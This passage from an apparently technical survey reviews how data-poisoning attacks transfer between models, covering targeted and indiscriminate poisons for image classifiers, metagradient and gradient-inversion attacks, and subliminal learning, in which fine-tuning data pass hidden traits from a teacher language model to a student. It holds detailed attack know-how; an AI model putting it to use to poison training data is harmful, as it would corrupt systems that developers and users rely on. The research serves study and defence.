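The results from the two attacks also conflict. MetaPoison's ResNet20 poisons transferred to VGG13 more than 70% of the time, while Geiping and colleagues' ResNet-18 poisons transferred to VGG11 only 8% of the time. The experiments used the same poison budget, but MetaPoison could also shift an image's colours, and its victims trained without crops and flips. Huang and colleagues used ten target images for each of two chosen pairs of classes, while Geiping and colleagues drew their cases at random. Transfer from a ResNet to a VGG therefore depends on more than the two architectures.

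Huang and colleagues also projected features from the last hidden layer of a fine-tuned network onto two dimensions. The poisons were far from the target image and did not fall among images of its class, but training still moved the target image across the class boundary. The projection could hide some similarity, but this result is evidence against the simplest feature-based explanation of targeted poisons, in which each poison carries the target image's features under a new label.

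### Optimizers, augmentation and pretraining data

Schwarzschild and colleagues also tested how much targeted poisons depend on the victim's training procedure. They reproduced the original tests of feature collision and convex polytope, then changed one part of each setup at a time.

The original feature-collision test fine-tuned every layer of a variant of AlexNet, an early image network, on all of CIFAR-10. The original convex-polytope test retrained only the last layer of a ResNet-18 on 500 images. In both cases the network had already trained on clean versions of the same images. The table shows success rates in percent over 100 trials.

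| Setup | Feature collision | Convex polytope |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 92 | 88 |
| Input normalization and augmentation, Adam optimizer | 42 | 37 |
| Input normalization and augmentation, stochastic gradient descent | 51 | 12 |
| ResNet-18 victim | 4 | 88 (unchanged) |
| Perturbation bound of 8/255 | 7 | 80 |
| Pretraining on CIFAR-100 instead | 16 | 100 |
| Victim with a different architecture from the surrogate | 4 | 16 |
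| Target image flipped left to right | 7 | 40 |

Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that models trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) are much harder to poison than those trained with Adam. This holds for the convex polytope attack, although they give its success rate as 19.09% in one place and 12% in another. The feature collision attack succeeded slightly more often with SGD, though the difference could be due to chance. Most of the drop in its success rate came from data augmentation and normalization.

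There is little evidence that separate pretraining data protect the victim. Feature collision's success rate fell from 92% to 16% when the pretraining data came from CIFAR-100 and so no longer overlapped with the fine-tuning data. But this test also replaced AlexNet with a ResNet-18, and the attack had succeeded only 4% of the time against a ResNet-18 with the original pretraining data. The change of architecture can therefore account for the whole fall. Convex polytope used a ResNet-18 in both tests, and its success rate rose from 88% to 100%.

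The same caution applies to the test on a different architecture. Feature collision succeeded 4% of the time when the attacker moved from AlexNet to a ResNet-18, but it did equally badly when ResNet-18 was the chosen architecture from the start, so the result is little evidence about transfer. Convex polytope's drop from 88% to 16% on a MobileNetV2 is better evidence of poor transfer, but only if MobileNetV2 is not unusually resistant to the attack.

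Dataset size affects the two attacks in opposite ways. Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the poison budget at 1% and increased the training set from 500 images to 50,000. The success rate of feature collision rose from 46% to 78%, while that of convex polytope fell from 100% to 26%. Which attack is stronger therefore depends on how much data the victim has, even if the attacker controls the same share of it.

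Some poisons are less sensitive to training details. Huang and colleagues made theirs with one learning rate, one batch size and no augmentation. Training the victim network with augmentation, or with a very different learning rate or batch size, reduced success only moderately. Poisons built on many partly trained networks may depend less on the details of any one training procedure.

### How many of the poisons do the work

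Even a successful set of poisons can contain many images that contribute little to the attack. Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, made 500 poisons for CIFAR-10 and searched for the smallest group that could make the attack succeed without the others and whose removal made it fail. This group contained about 8% of the poisons when the victim model was trained from scratch, and about 90% when only a last layer was trained on frozen features.

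One explanation for why it is harder to poison a network when every layer trains is that the poison has to match a larger gradient. With a frozen feature extractor, it has to match only the gradient of the final layer, which has about 5,000 weights in a ResNet-18 with ten classes. When every layer trains, the gradient has about 11 million entries, and a small change to the pixels can match it for only a few starting images.

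However, the comparison mixes two attacks, gradient matching for training from scratch and bullseye polytope for frozen extractors. Bullseye polytope arranges its poisons around the target image as a group. The percentages are also hard to interpret as a measure of strength, because if an attack needs 450 of its 500 poisons, each may contribute only a little, while if 40 are enough, those 40 must be strong. The result from training from scratch is more informative, because the other 460 poisons together could not make the attack succeed.

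Yang and colleagues think that effective poisons start from images with sharp regions of the loss nearby, where a small change to the pixels can greatly change the direction of the parameter gradient. For evasion, sharp features of the surrogate's loss surface tend not to transfer. If this also holds for poisoning, the few poisons that are effective on one architecture may be the least likely to work on another. Yang and colleagues did not test this, since their aim was a defence. They found that the gradients of effective poisons become isolated from those of other images during training, and they used this isolation to find and remove the poisons.

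### Which test images are easy to attack

Success also depends heavily on the target image. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Samples Are Equal*, used gradient matching to try to make models misclassify each of 100 CIFAR-10 aeroplane images as each of the other nine classes, and tested every attempt on eight newly trained victim models. The success rates varied widely, so an average over random images can hide many that are hard to attack.

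To predict the difference without running an attack, they train several clean models and record how often each one classifies the image correctly *during* training. For $M$ models and $N$ epochs, the *ergodic prediction accuracy* is

$$\text{EPA}=\frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\{f_{m,n}(x_t)=y_t\}.$$

Models learn images with an EPA near 1 early and keep getting them right. In each class, Xu and colleagues selected the 50 images with the highest EPA and the 50 with the lowest. Among aeroplanes, gradient matching succeeded 47.28% of the time on the high group and 93.83% on the low group. Attacks succeeded 22% of the time on one car with an EPA of 0.9988 and 99% of the time on another with an EPA of 0.0275.

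Part of this gap arises because a clean model almost never recognizes the second car, so the attacker rarely has to overcome a correct prediction. In 1,135 of 9,000 combinations of image and attacker's class, the clean model already gave the image that class. But the gap persisted when Xu and colleagues, using a frozen extractor, kept only images that every clean model classified correctly at the end of training. Bullseye polytope succeeded on 49.8% of attempts in the high group and 94.7% in the low group, and feature collision succeeded on 1.2% and 28.4%.

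EPA separates the extremes much better than it ranks ordinary images. Across 200 randomly chosen aeroplanes, its correlation with attack success was −0.511 for bullseye polytope but only −0.144 for gradient matching, where it accounts for about 2% of the variation in success. On TinyImageNet, EPA did not predict success consistently. In one test, gradient matching succeeded on 65.6% of attempts for images with high EPA and 25% for those with low EPA, the reverse of the pattern on CIFAR-10. Xu and colleagues attribute this to noisy training with only 500 images per class.

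EPA also ignores which wrong class the attacker wants. For this they propose the *poisoning distance*, the smallest single step that changes the prediction:

$$\delta=\min\{\eta>0:\ f(x_t;\,w-\eta\,\nabla_w\ell(x_t,y_{\text{adv}};w))=y_{\text{adv}}\}.$$

This distance is a close counterpart of the distance from an image to the decision boundary in evasion, but here the image stays fixed and the parameters move. Attacks were generally easier when the distance was shorter. For ships, the average distance was 0.119 for the hardest wrong class, where attacks succeeded 67% of the time, and 0.085 for the easiest, where they succeeded 93%. For horses, however, the easier class had the longer distance.

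A larger poison budget does not remove the difference between images. In one test on CIFAR-10, attacks on ten images with high EPA succeeded 63.8% of the time at a budget of 1% and 72.5% at 5%. Attacks on ten images with low EPA succeeded 70% of the time at a budget of only 0.1%.

All these attacks used the victim's own architecture and training method, so they do not measure transfer, but they do complicate measuring it. If an image is hard for every architecture to learn, poisons aimed at it may succeed on many victims even if those victims' gradients have little in common. Transfer rates measured on ten target images, as in *MetaPoison*, could be quite different for another ten.

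### Evasion and targeted poisoning under the same limits

Most tests of transfer change the victim's architecture or training data and leave the attacker well informed about everything else. In *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018) studied both evasion and poisoning under broader limits on the attacker's knowledge of the input features and learning algorithm, its access to training examples, and which features it could change.

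For images, their poisoning attack, StingRay, starts with training pictures that already have the label the attacker wants and lie close to the target image in feature space. It alters them with a modified version of JSMA, an evasion attack that uses the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to the pixels to choose which pixels to change. The changes are meant to bring the poison's features closer to the target image's in the network's third hidden layer. Suciu and colleagues expected features from an earlier layer to transfer better but to require larger changes to the image.

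StingRay uses JSMA partly because it had transferred well as an evasion attack. This assumes that what helps an adversarial example transfer will also help a poison transfer. That is reasonable when the victim's features change little, but the image classifier StingRay attacks updates all its layers on the poisoned data.

Suciu and colleagues found that the existing evasion attack they tested was less effective under the broader limits, and concluded that transferable adversarial examples are harder to make than researchers had believed. Their poisoning attack, StingRay, worked against an image classifier, an Android malware detector and two systems that predict security incidents, including in tests with a weakened attacker. If an evasion attacker can change only a few features of an input, the remaining features may be enough for the victim to classify it correctly, but a poisoner with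 the same restriction can sometimes compensate by adding more poisons.

This comparison covers only one attack of each kind, so it does not show that targeted poisons generally transfer better than adversarial examples. StingRay's image test also favored the poisoner. The victim had already trained on clean data and then updated on batches that were one eighth, one half or entirely poison, and Suciu and colleagues kept whichever share worked best.

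## How a poison's effect builds up over a training run

A network trained from scratch sees each poisoned image many times, with different parameters each time. Many of the attacks described so far use the surrogate's parameters from only one point in training. Gradient matching, the method of Geiping and colleagues, uses a fully trained surrogate, and Demontis and colleagues compute their poisoning gradient at the point where training has converged. Following a small change to a poisoned image through every step of training shows what this leaves out.

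### From one derivative to a sum over steps

Gradient descent with learning rate η updates the parameters by

$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta\,\nabla_w\mathcal L(x',w_t).$$

Suppose the attacker changes the poisoned image $x'$ by a small amount $dx'$ and the victim trains again from the same starting values. At each step the parameters shift for two reasons. The altered image contributes a different parameter gradient, and because earlier steps have already shifted the parameters, so does every other training image. To first order,

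$$dw_{t+1}=(I-\eta H_t)\,dw_t-\eta\,M_t^\top dx',$$

where $M_t$ and $H_t$ are the mixed derivative and the Hessian from the earlier derivation, now taken at the parameters of step $t$. Starting from $dw_0=0$ and applying this rule $T$ times gives the change in the trained parameters. The attacker's loss $L$ depends on the poison only through those parameters, so the poisoning gradient is

$$G=-\eta\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}M_t\,(I-\eta H_{t+1})\cdots(I-\eta H_{T-1})\,\nabla_wL(w_T).$$

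Each term starts with $M_t$, the effect of the poison's pixels on the update at step $t$. The factors after it carry that effect through the rest of training. With small batches, $M_t$ is zero whenever the batch does not contain the poisoned image. An evasion attack needs only the input gradient at the final parameters, which involves no sum over training steps and, given those parameters, does not depend on how training reached them.

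The carrying factors can shrink or enlarge an early effect. In a direction where the training loss has curvature $h$, each factor multiplies the effect by $1-\eta h$. With a learning rate $\eta$ of 0.1 and a curvature of 1, the effect shrinks by a tenth at every step, and only 0.5% of it remains after 50 steps. In a flat direction, the effect stays the same size. If the loss curves downward, with a curvature of −1, the effect grows by a tenth at every step and is almost 14,000 times as large after 100 steps.

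If $M$ and $H$ stay constant and training runs long enough, the products add up to $H^{-1}$, which gives the earlier formula for convergence as a special case. In a flat direction $H^{-1}$ does not exist, but the sum after $T$ steps is $\eta T$, so the step-by-step formula also works for networks whose training stops before reaching a minimum.

Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues used this idea to attack neural networks in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017). Storing the parameters from every step would have taken too much memory, so they ran the updates in reverse and recovered each earlier set of parameters from the next one. They also reported that the poisons transferred between learning algorithms, which to their knowledge nobody had tested before.

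### The same last step after different histories

The terms of the sum can even have opposite signs. For example, suppose a model with one weight predicts $wx$ from a single pixel $x$, with loss $\tfrac12(wx-y)^2$. Its parameter gradient is $(wx-y)x$, and the mixed derivative is $2wx-y$. For a pixel and label both equal to 1, the mixed derivative is −1 at the start of training, when $w=0$, and +1 at the end, when $w=1$. Brightening the pixel therefore pushes the weight up early in training but down at the end, because a brighter pixel needs a smaller weight to fit the label.

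An invented example shows what this could do to transfer. Suppose that training takes three steps and that the poison has two pixels. Each vector below is the whole contribution of one step to the poisoning gradient, including the factors that carry it forward:

$$\text{surrogate: }(2,0)+(2,0)+(0,1)=(4,1),\qquad\text{victim: }(-1,0)+(-1,0)+(0,1)=(-2,1).$$

At the last step the two models respond identically, with a cosine of 1. But the cosine between the totals is

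$$\cos\theta=\frac{4\cdot(-2)+1\cdot1}{\sqrt{17}\,\sqrt5}\approx-0.76 .$$

Moving the poison a distance $r$ along the surrogate's total would lower the victim's loss by about $1.7r$, while a white-box attack would raise it by about $2.2r$. An attacker who compared only the last step would instead expect the poison to transfer perfectly.

The numbers are made up, but research on real networks supports the idea behind them. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Hoogland, 2025) predicts that one training example's influence on another can change sign between stages of learning. The paper confirms this in a toy model and finds that, in language models, the influence of individual tokens changes at known stages of development.

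Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, measured how much the timing of an example matters. They used the same product of factors as above to estimate the effect of removing a piece of text from a single training step. In a language model with 410 million parameters, influence was high very briefly at the start, stayed low for a long time, and then rose gradually toward the end. Choosing good training data during only the first 4% of training gave about half the benefit of choosing it throughout.

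Their analysis also shows that an early example loses influence if similar examples follow it, because the model learns much the same thing from the later ones. The formula for convergence cannot express either effect, since it gives two identical training examples the same influence wherever they appear in training. Two victims with the same architecture and data could therefore respond differently to a poison just because they saw the images in a different order.

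Poisoning gradients have one entry per pixel, whatever the model, so one could directly compare their totals over a training run for a ResNet and a VGG. None of the papers below reports that comparison, but they do test, in different ways, whether accounting for more of the training run helps the attack.

### Poisons from a surrogate's checkpoints

Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Ensemble Protection*, start from the attack of Fowl and colleagues, which makes class-targeted adversarial examples on one finished surrogate. They save copies of the surrogate, called *checkpoints*, at regular intervals during its training on clean images, then look for perturbations that fool all of them. At each step of the search, they add up the input gradients from the checkpoints:

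$$\sum_{k}\nabla_x\,\ell\big(g(y),\,x,\,\hat w_k\big),$$

where $\hat w_k$ are the parameters of checkpoint $k$ and $g(y)$ is the wrong class assigned to class $y$. This is still an evasion attack. Nothing in it depends on how the victim's parameters will respond to the poison, so it avoids the long sum above altogether.

On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, Chen and colleagues compared the input gradients of ResNet18 checkpoints saved after 24, 48, 72, 96 and 120 epochs of training. The gradients were close to orthogonal, and differed about as much as those of five separate architectures.

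Gradients that are close to orthogonal can still be related, however. Zhang and colleagues showed that attacks can transfer well even when the cosine between two networks' input gradients is small. Chen and colleagues averaged the absolute values of cosines, so their averages cannot show whether two gradients tend to point in the same direction or in opposite ones.

They then compared poisons made from one fully trained network, from 30 checkpoints and from 30 separately trained networks. The separate networks used the victims' five architectures, with six random initializations of each. The table shows percent accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images when the attacker altered every training image by at most 2/255, a quarter of the usual bound.

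| Surrogates | ResNet18 | SENet18 | VGG16 | DenseNet121 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One finished ResNet18 | 41.35 | 40.54 | 52.22 | 43.28 | 48.04 |
| 30 finished networks | 16.32 | 16.91 | 29.19 | 16.74 | 20.34 |
| 30 checkpoints of one ResNet18 | 19.92 | 17.81 | 28.12 | 18.07 | 22.48 |
| 15 checkpoints, full method | 14.68 | 15.93 | 23.66 | 15.02 | 17.99 |

Using checkpoints more than halves the victims' accuracy without increasing total computation. The full method also moves each image's internal features toward the average features of the wrong class at every checkpoint, and it reduces the noise in the combined gradient. Together, these changes lower the five victims' average accuracy from 45.10% to 17.47%.

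All the checkpoints come from a ResNet18, so the results for the other four architectures show transfer between architectures. Poisons made with thirty checkpoints of one network work almost as well as poisons made with thirty networks that include the victim's own architecture, and they take a thirtieth of the training compute. Going from 30 checkpoints to 120 did not reliably improve the poison.

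Chen and colleagues think the method works because it targets the whole training process instead of one static network. But poisons made from 30 finished networks, which represent only the end of training, were slightly stronger than those made from 30 checkpoints without the refinements. This makes their explanation doubtful. The benefit could come from using many different input gradients, whether or not they belong to different stages of training. This would fit the feature account, because a perturbation that fools many different networks is more likely to contain features that a new network will also learn.

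The same team found that networks training on clean images, even DenseNet121 and VGG16, misclassify these poisons at nearly every stage. But such networks recognize images with autoregressive noise about as well as clean ones. Autoregressive noise is still an effective poison, so a poison does not need to fool networks during clean training.

Transfer was much less even on CIFAR-100. At the same bound, four of the five architectures ended with 19% to 28% accuracy, but VGG16 reached 66.73%, not far below the roughly 75% that networks reach on clean data. Chen and colleagues do not explain the exception. VGG networks were also the hardest to poison in Geiping and colleagues' targeted attack, though that attack was very different.

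### Early stopping

A poison's effect also depends on when the victim stops training. In *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective* (2022), Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 for 100 epochs on each of 25 poisoned versions of CIFAR-10 and measured its accuracy on clean test images after every epoch. Class-targeted poisons, which they made with 250 steps of PGD using code from Fowl and colleagues, left the network with 8.15% accuracy at the end of training. But the network had reached 57.30% earlier, and stopping at epoch 8 would have made the poison about seven times less effective.

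They therefore judge poisons by *peak accuracy*, the highest accuracy the victim reaches at any point. They measured learning speed by the first epoch in which the training loss fell below 0.5. Poisons that the network learned faster generally had lower peak accuracy. This makes sense if the perturbation is a shortcut that the network learns instead of the visible content.

Their best poison used no surrogate. It gave each class its own faint pattern of four coloured squares, and the network never exceeded 24.51% accuracy during training. With error-minimizing poisons, accuracy peaked at about 33%. When the pattern for each class was random noise with 1,024 separate regions, final accuracy was about as low as with four squares (11.64% and 11.45%), but accuracy peaked at 66.58%.

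The relation with learning speed is an imperfect correlation across 25 quite different poisons. Patterns with more regions were generally faster to learn, but those with 4 or 16 regions had the lowest peaks. The team also acknowledges that the threshold of 0.5 is arbitrary, and about 85% of the poisons had reached it by the tenth epoch.

Early stopping works only if the victim can tell when to stop. Chen and colleagues held out 2,500 poisoned images for validation and found that accuracy on them stayed close to training accuracy, so a victim would have had no reason to stop early. They concluded that early stopping is a poor defence. This is compatible with the peak that Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found, because they measured it on clean images, which a victim with wholly poisoned data would not have. A few hundred clean images would be enough to choose a stopping point, though far too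 few to train a good classifier.

Because a poison's effect changes during training, transfer is harder to measure in most studies, which report only final accuracy. The effect could reach similar peaks in two victim models at different times, making the models look very different after a fixed number of epochs. A poison that seems to transfer badly might just act more slowly on the second architecture.

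### Whether attacks that transfer better make better poisons

If one explanation covered both kinds of transfer, adversarial examples that fool more networks should also make stronger poisons. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested this by measuring how often four networks trained on clean data (a ResNet-18, a VGG-19, a MobileNet and a GoogLeNet) misclassified the images from nine adversarial poisons. For comparison, they did the same with the random class noise. The table gives the average misclassification rate for the four networks, followed by the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on the same images.

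| Perturbation | Fooling rate, % | Peak accuracy after poisoning, % | Final accuracy after poisoning, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 17.34 | 83.43 | 61.84 |
| Momentum attack, 10 steps | 33.63 | 71.18 | 25.27 |
| Momentum attack, 250 steps | 38.12 | 70.20 | 12.36 |
| Momentum attack, 100 steps | 41.46 | 69.05 | 14.58 |
| PGD, 100 steps | 80.26 | 45.02 | 11.59 |
| PGD, 250 steps | 91.70 | 57.30 | 8.15 |
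| Recolouring | 59.64 | 87.09 | 86.93 |
| Recolouring and warping | 84.52 | 83.82 | 83.37 |
| Recolouring, warping and PGD | 91.13 | 80.31 | 80.00 |
| Random noise for each class | 12.14 | 66.58 | 11.64 |

The momentum attack follows a running average of input gradients instead of the latest gradient alone. Recolouring maps every colour in an image to a slightly different colour, and warping slightly shifts parts of the image. Recolouring and warping need not stay within the usual bound of 8/255 per pixel.

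PGD with 250 steps and the attack that combines all three kinds of change fooled the four clean networks equally often, but a network trained on the PGD examples had 8.15% accuracy, while one trained on the combined attack's examples had 80.00%. Random noise fooled clean networks only 12.14% of the time but was almost as strong a poison as PGD. Fooling clean networks is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for an attack to work as a poison.

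Sandoval-Segura and colleagues conclude that stronger and more transferable attacks do not necessarily make better poisons. Their figures support this across different types of attack, since the rank correlation between fooling rate and final accuracy is only about −0.1 over all nine adversarial poisons. But over the six that only add a bounded perturbation to the pixels, the correlation is −0.94 for both final and peak accuracy, so among similar attacks, the ones that transferred better did make stronger poisons.

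The comparison covers only six attacks, and they differ in more than their fooling rates. The 10-step and 100-step PGD poisons came from a ResNet-50, and the others from a ResNet-18. That difference also makes it hard to say why 100 steps gave a lower peak than 250. Still, the pattern is what the feature account would predict. A perturbation with stronger features of another class should fool more networks and also teach a new network more about the wrong class.

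Recolouring may be an exception because it can push an image across many networks' decision boundaries without adding a pattern that identifies its label. A network trained on such images would have to keep using their visible content. The experiments did not test this explanation.

### Differentiating through the whole run

The attacks on checkpoints and the synthetic patterns all avoid computing the poisoning gradient. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* computes it exactly, accounting for every step of training. A *metagradient* is the derivative of a trained model's performance with respect to any setting of the training process. The poisoning gradient is the metagradient with respect to the pixels of some training images.

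The calculation goes backward from the last step, so it needs the parameters from every step in reverse order. Saving them all would take too much storage, so the method saves a few and reruns short stretches of training to recover the rest. This works as long as each rerun repeats the original training exactly, with the same images in the same order. Storage then grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

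Even when computed exactly, metagradients were often infinite under standard training procedures and generally useless for improving anything. One possible cause is the product of factors in the derivation, since a small effect that grows by 10% at every step soon becomes enormous. Even a finite gradient is of little use if a tiny change to the data changes it completely.

Engstrom and colleagues therefore looked for training procedures whose results change smoothly with the data. They trained a small ResNet-9 three times: on the original images, on images shifted by a small amount in a random direction, and on images shifted twice as far. If $\theta^0$, $\theta^1$ and $\theta^2$ are the three sets of trained parameters, their measure of smoothness is

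$$\hat S=\sum_i\frac{d_i}{\sum_j d_j}\,\mathrm{sign}(\theta^1_i-\theta^0_i)\,\mathrm{sign}(\theta^2_i-\theta^1_i),\qquad d_i=|\theta^2_i-\theta^0_i| .$$

The score equals 1 if every parameter keeps moving in the same direction when the shift doubles. When it is near zero, the direction of the first movement does little to predict the direction of the second. Standard training scored poorly. Like the earlier normalization and smaller outputs already mentioned, making the network wider improved the score, usually with a small loss of accuracy. Networks with higher scores were much easier to damage by following the metagradient.

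The victim trained on 40,000 CIFAR-10 images, of which the attacker could replace 1,000 (2.5%). The attacker could use any pixel values within the normal range and could also change the labels. The attack reduced accuracy from 92% to 78%, below the 83% that a single-layer network reaches when trained on clean data.

Gradient canceling, the strongest earlier attack, reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point under the same conditions. It is designed to lead training to a damaged set of parameters. The larger effect on CIFAR-10 mentioned earlier depended on pixel values that no real image has.

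The attack also depends less on a single training run than its method might suggest. Each time the team improved the poisons, they tested them on a new network with different starting values and a different order of images. However, these networks all used the smoothed training procedure, which a real victim would have no reason to adopt.

The paper tests transfer to another kind of victim once. When the team trained a corresponding network in the standard way on the same poisons, its accuracy fell from 92.8% to 82.6%. This drop of 10.2 points is about 70% of the original effect. The standard network differed from the original victim in where its normalization layers were placed, how it combined neighbouring pixels and the scale of its output. The paper does not test a different architecture, such as a VGG or a vision transformer, so it shows that the poisons still work after modest changes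 to the victim, but not that they transfer widely.

The result still matters for choosing a surrogate. The attacker deliberately used a surrogate that differed from the standard victim, because the victim's own metagradient would have been useless. Smooth surrogates also helped in the experiments of Demontis and colleagues, partly by making it easier to find a good poison. But smoothness here means that the trained *parameters* change gradually with the training data, and a wider network can be smoother in this sense even though it has more capacity. The original capacity account implies that a surrogate with less capacity would be better. No experiment has yet varied this kind of smoothness and measured transfer, so whether it predicts transfer is unknown.

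### How much poison a given model requires

Gradient canceling avoids the training path by making the total parameter gradient zero at the damaged parameters $w$ that the attacker has chosen. *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* asks when this is possible at all. Let κ be the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of clean ones. The parameters $w$ are *reachable* if some set of poisons satisfies

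$$g_{\text{clean}}(w)+\kappa\,g_{\text{poison}}(w)=0,$$

where each $g$ is an average parameter gradient.

For logistic regression with two classes, the smallest sufficient κ has a simple formula. Multiply each input by its label, +1 or −1, to get $\tilde x$, and let $t=w^\top\tilde x$ be the margin by which $w$ classifies it correctly. The component of its parameter gradient along $w$ is

$$w^\top g=-\frac{t}{1+e^{t}} ,$$

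which is never below about −0.28. A poison with a large margin hardly affects training, because the model already classifies it with confidence. One with a very small margin affects training more, but hardly along $w$. If the clean data have a positive component $c=w^\top g_{\text{clean}}$, they pull the weights back toward zero, and each poison can resist with a force of at most 0.28. The attacker therefore needs

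$$\kappa\ \ge\ \tau=\frac{c}{0.28}\approx3.6\,c .$$

No algorithm can produce $w$ with fewer poisons. This amount is also enough if inputs are unrestricted and $c$ is nonzero. Least-squares regression has no such threshold. A single extreme example can have an arbitrarily large gradient, so an attacker can reach any parameters with any positive share of poison.

The threshold depends on a model's parameters, so two models that make the same predictions can have different thresholds. Halving all the weights of a linear classifier, for example, leaves every predicted label unchanged. For one damaged classifier of handwritten digits, halving the weights lowered the threshold from 1.15 to 0.54. With a poison budget of 3%, aiming for the halved weights increased the drop in accuracy from 22.97 to 44.11 points. An attacker can thus do more harm by aiming for a less confident version of the same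 bad model.

For neural networks, reaching the corresponding threshold is necessary but not sufficient to produce the chosen parameters. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, those parameters were 21.69 points less accurate than the clean model, and the estimated threshold was a κ of 1.29, which means more poisoned images than clean ones. The estimate uses the two-class formula because it predicted success better, although the proven bound for ten classes is about a quarter as large. At a κ of 1.29, with unrestricted pixel values, the attack lowered accuracy by 19.98 points. The 13.73-point drop reported earlier came at a κ of only 0.03, far below either threshold, so an attacker can do considerable damage without reaching the chosen parameters.

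Reachability explains little about transfer. A zero gradient allows training to stop at the chosen parameters, but a network that starts from random values may never reach them. The condition also refers to one set of parameters, so it doesn't apply to a network with another architecture. To work by this method on two architectures, a poison would have to cancel the clean gradient in both. The attack also assumes detailed knowledge of the victim, including its architecture and clean training data, which the paper lists as a limitation.

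### New poison at every step

A fixed poison has to work at every stage of training, and the contributions from different steps can partly cancel. An attacker who could replace the poison before each step would avoid this. If $G_t$ is the contribution of step $t$ to the poisoning gradient, then perturbations of length $r$ can raise the loss, to first order, by

$$r\,\Big\lVert\sum_tG_t\Big\rVert\ \text{ with one fixed perturbation, and }\ r\sum_t\lVert G_t\rVert\ \text{ with a new one at each step.}$$

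These are $2.2r$ and $3r$ for the victim in the invented example. The gap would be much wider in a long training run whose contributions often changed sign.

*Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, Usunier and El-Mhamdi, 2025) studies an attacker with this ability. It starts from attacks on *distributed learning*, in which many computers train one model together by sending in parameter gradients. A malicious participant can send any gradient, and even one can ruin the model. A poisoner can send only images, and an image with 3,072 pixel values cannot produce every possible gradient of a network with far more parameters. Bouaziz and colleagues asked how much of the same damage an attacker can still do under this restriction.

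At each step, the attacker uses the victim's current parameters to compute a harmful gradient, then searches for images whose parameter gradients match it as closely as possible. The attacker does not see the victim's clean batch, so it estimates that batch's gradient from other images drawn from the same source. The most effective harmful gradient came from an attack called *Little is Enough*, which shifts each entry of the average clean gradient by a multiple of that entry's normal variation so that the result is not an obvious outlier.

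The victim was a small convolutional network that reached about 67% accuracy on CIFAR-10 without an attack. With plain stochastic gradient descent and poisons making up 1% of each batch, training collapsed in three out of four runs. Poisons based on two other harmful gradients, one opposed to the clean gradient and one at right angles to it, slowed training only slightly at the same 1% share. When sent directly as gradients, all three attacks reduced accuracy to about 10%, the level of random guessing. Poisoned images can therefore sometimes do as much damage as arbitrary gradients, but less reliably.

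The victim's optimizer mattered a lot. With Adam, which rescales each update, direct gradient attacks still reduced the network to guessing, but the poisoned images did not. At a poison share of 20%, the most effective version of Little is Enough delayed the network's best epoch from the 4th to the 22nd and lowered its best validation accuracy from 67.1% to 62.1%. Schwarzschild and colleagues found the reverse for the convex polytope attack. Neither optimizer is safer in general, because each turns a poison's gradient into a parameter change differently.

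Stricter limits on the images made the attack weaker, and early stopping reduced the damage here too. Small vision transformers trained with Adam were also vulnerable, but less so and only at higher shares of poison. The attacker made new poisons for each of these networks, so this shows that the method works on more than one architecture but doesn't show that the poisons transfer.

The attack did not involve transfer, because the attacker read the victim's parameters before every step. Bouaziz and colleagues leave the use of a surrogate's parameters to future work. The surrogate would have to stay similar to the victim throughout training. This will probably be difficult, because in Chen and colleagues' checkpoints even a single network's input gradients change almost completely between epochs 24 and 48.

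## Fine-tuning data that change the behaviour of language models

A surrogate that has to stay similar to its victim throughout training would do best to start as an exact copy of it, as routinely happens with language models. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next *token* (a word or piece of a word). Developers *pretrain* the model on a huge amount of text and then *fine-tune* it on a much smaller set of examples, which another copy of the same model often generates.

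Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, found that such examples can pass on traits they do not appear to contain. In their best-known experiment, the researchers use a *system prompt* (standing instructions placed before the user's request) to tell a *teacher* model that it loves owls. The teacher then continues lists of random numbers, and the researchers discard every answer that contains anything else. They fine-tune a *student*, the same model without the system prompt, on the remaining lists. The student names the owl as its favourite animal much more often than before fine-tuning.

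The trait can also be a skill. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student got better at counting letters by training on a letter-counting teacher's answers to ordinary instructions. A control student, trained on the original model's answers, stayed at its starting accuracy of 26.6%.

The teacher here corresponds to the surrogate and the student to the victim, though nobody needs to intend an attack. Transfer between different models mostly failed in the original experiments. For example, *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) notes that the effect fell to nearly zero when a Qwen model was trained on data from GPT-4o.

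### One small step from the same parameters

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains why a shared starting point helps. Suppose that teacher and student both start with parameters $w_0$. The teacher acquires its trait by taking one small step of size η down the gradient of some loss $L_T$, such as a loss that is low when the model names owls:

$$w_T=w_0+\eta\,d,\qquad d=-\nabla L_T(w_0).$$

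The student then takes one small step toward imitating the teacher's outputs, on inputs of any kind. The theorem states that the angle between this step and the teacher's is never more than 90 degrees. If it is less than 90 degrees, the student's step also lowers $L_T$, so the student acquires some of the trait without training on any examples of it.

The proof is short if the student minimizes squared error. Let $f(x,w)$ be the model's outputs on input $x$, and let $J$ be the matrix of their derivatives with respect to the parameters at $w_0$. To first order, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by $\eta\,Jd$. The student's parameter gradient is then $-\eta\,J^\top Jd$, and a step of size α changes its parameters by

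$$\Delta w=\alpha\eta\,J^\top Jd,\qquad\text{so}\qquad d^\top\Delta w=\alpha\eta\,\lVert Jd\rVert^2\ge0 .$$

Since $d$ points along the negative gradient of $L_T$, $L_T$ falls by the same amount, $\alpha\eta\lVert Jd\rVert^2$. Language models use cross-entropy instead of squared error, which puts an extra matrix between $J^\top$ and $J$ but cannot make the product negative.

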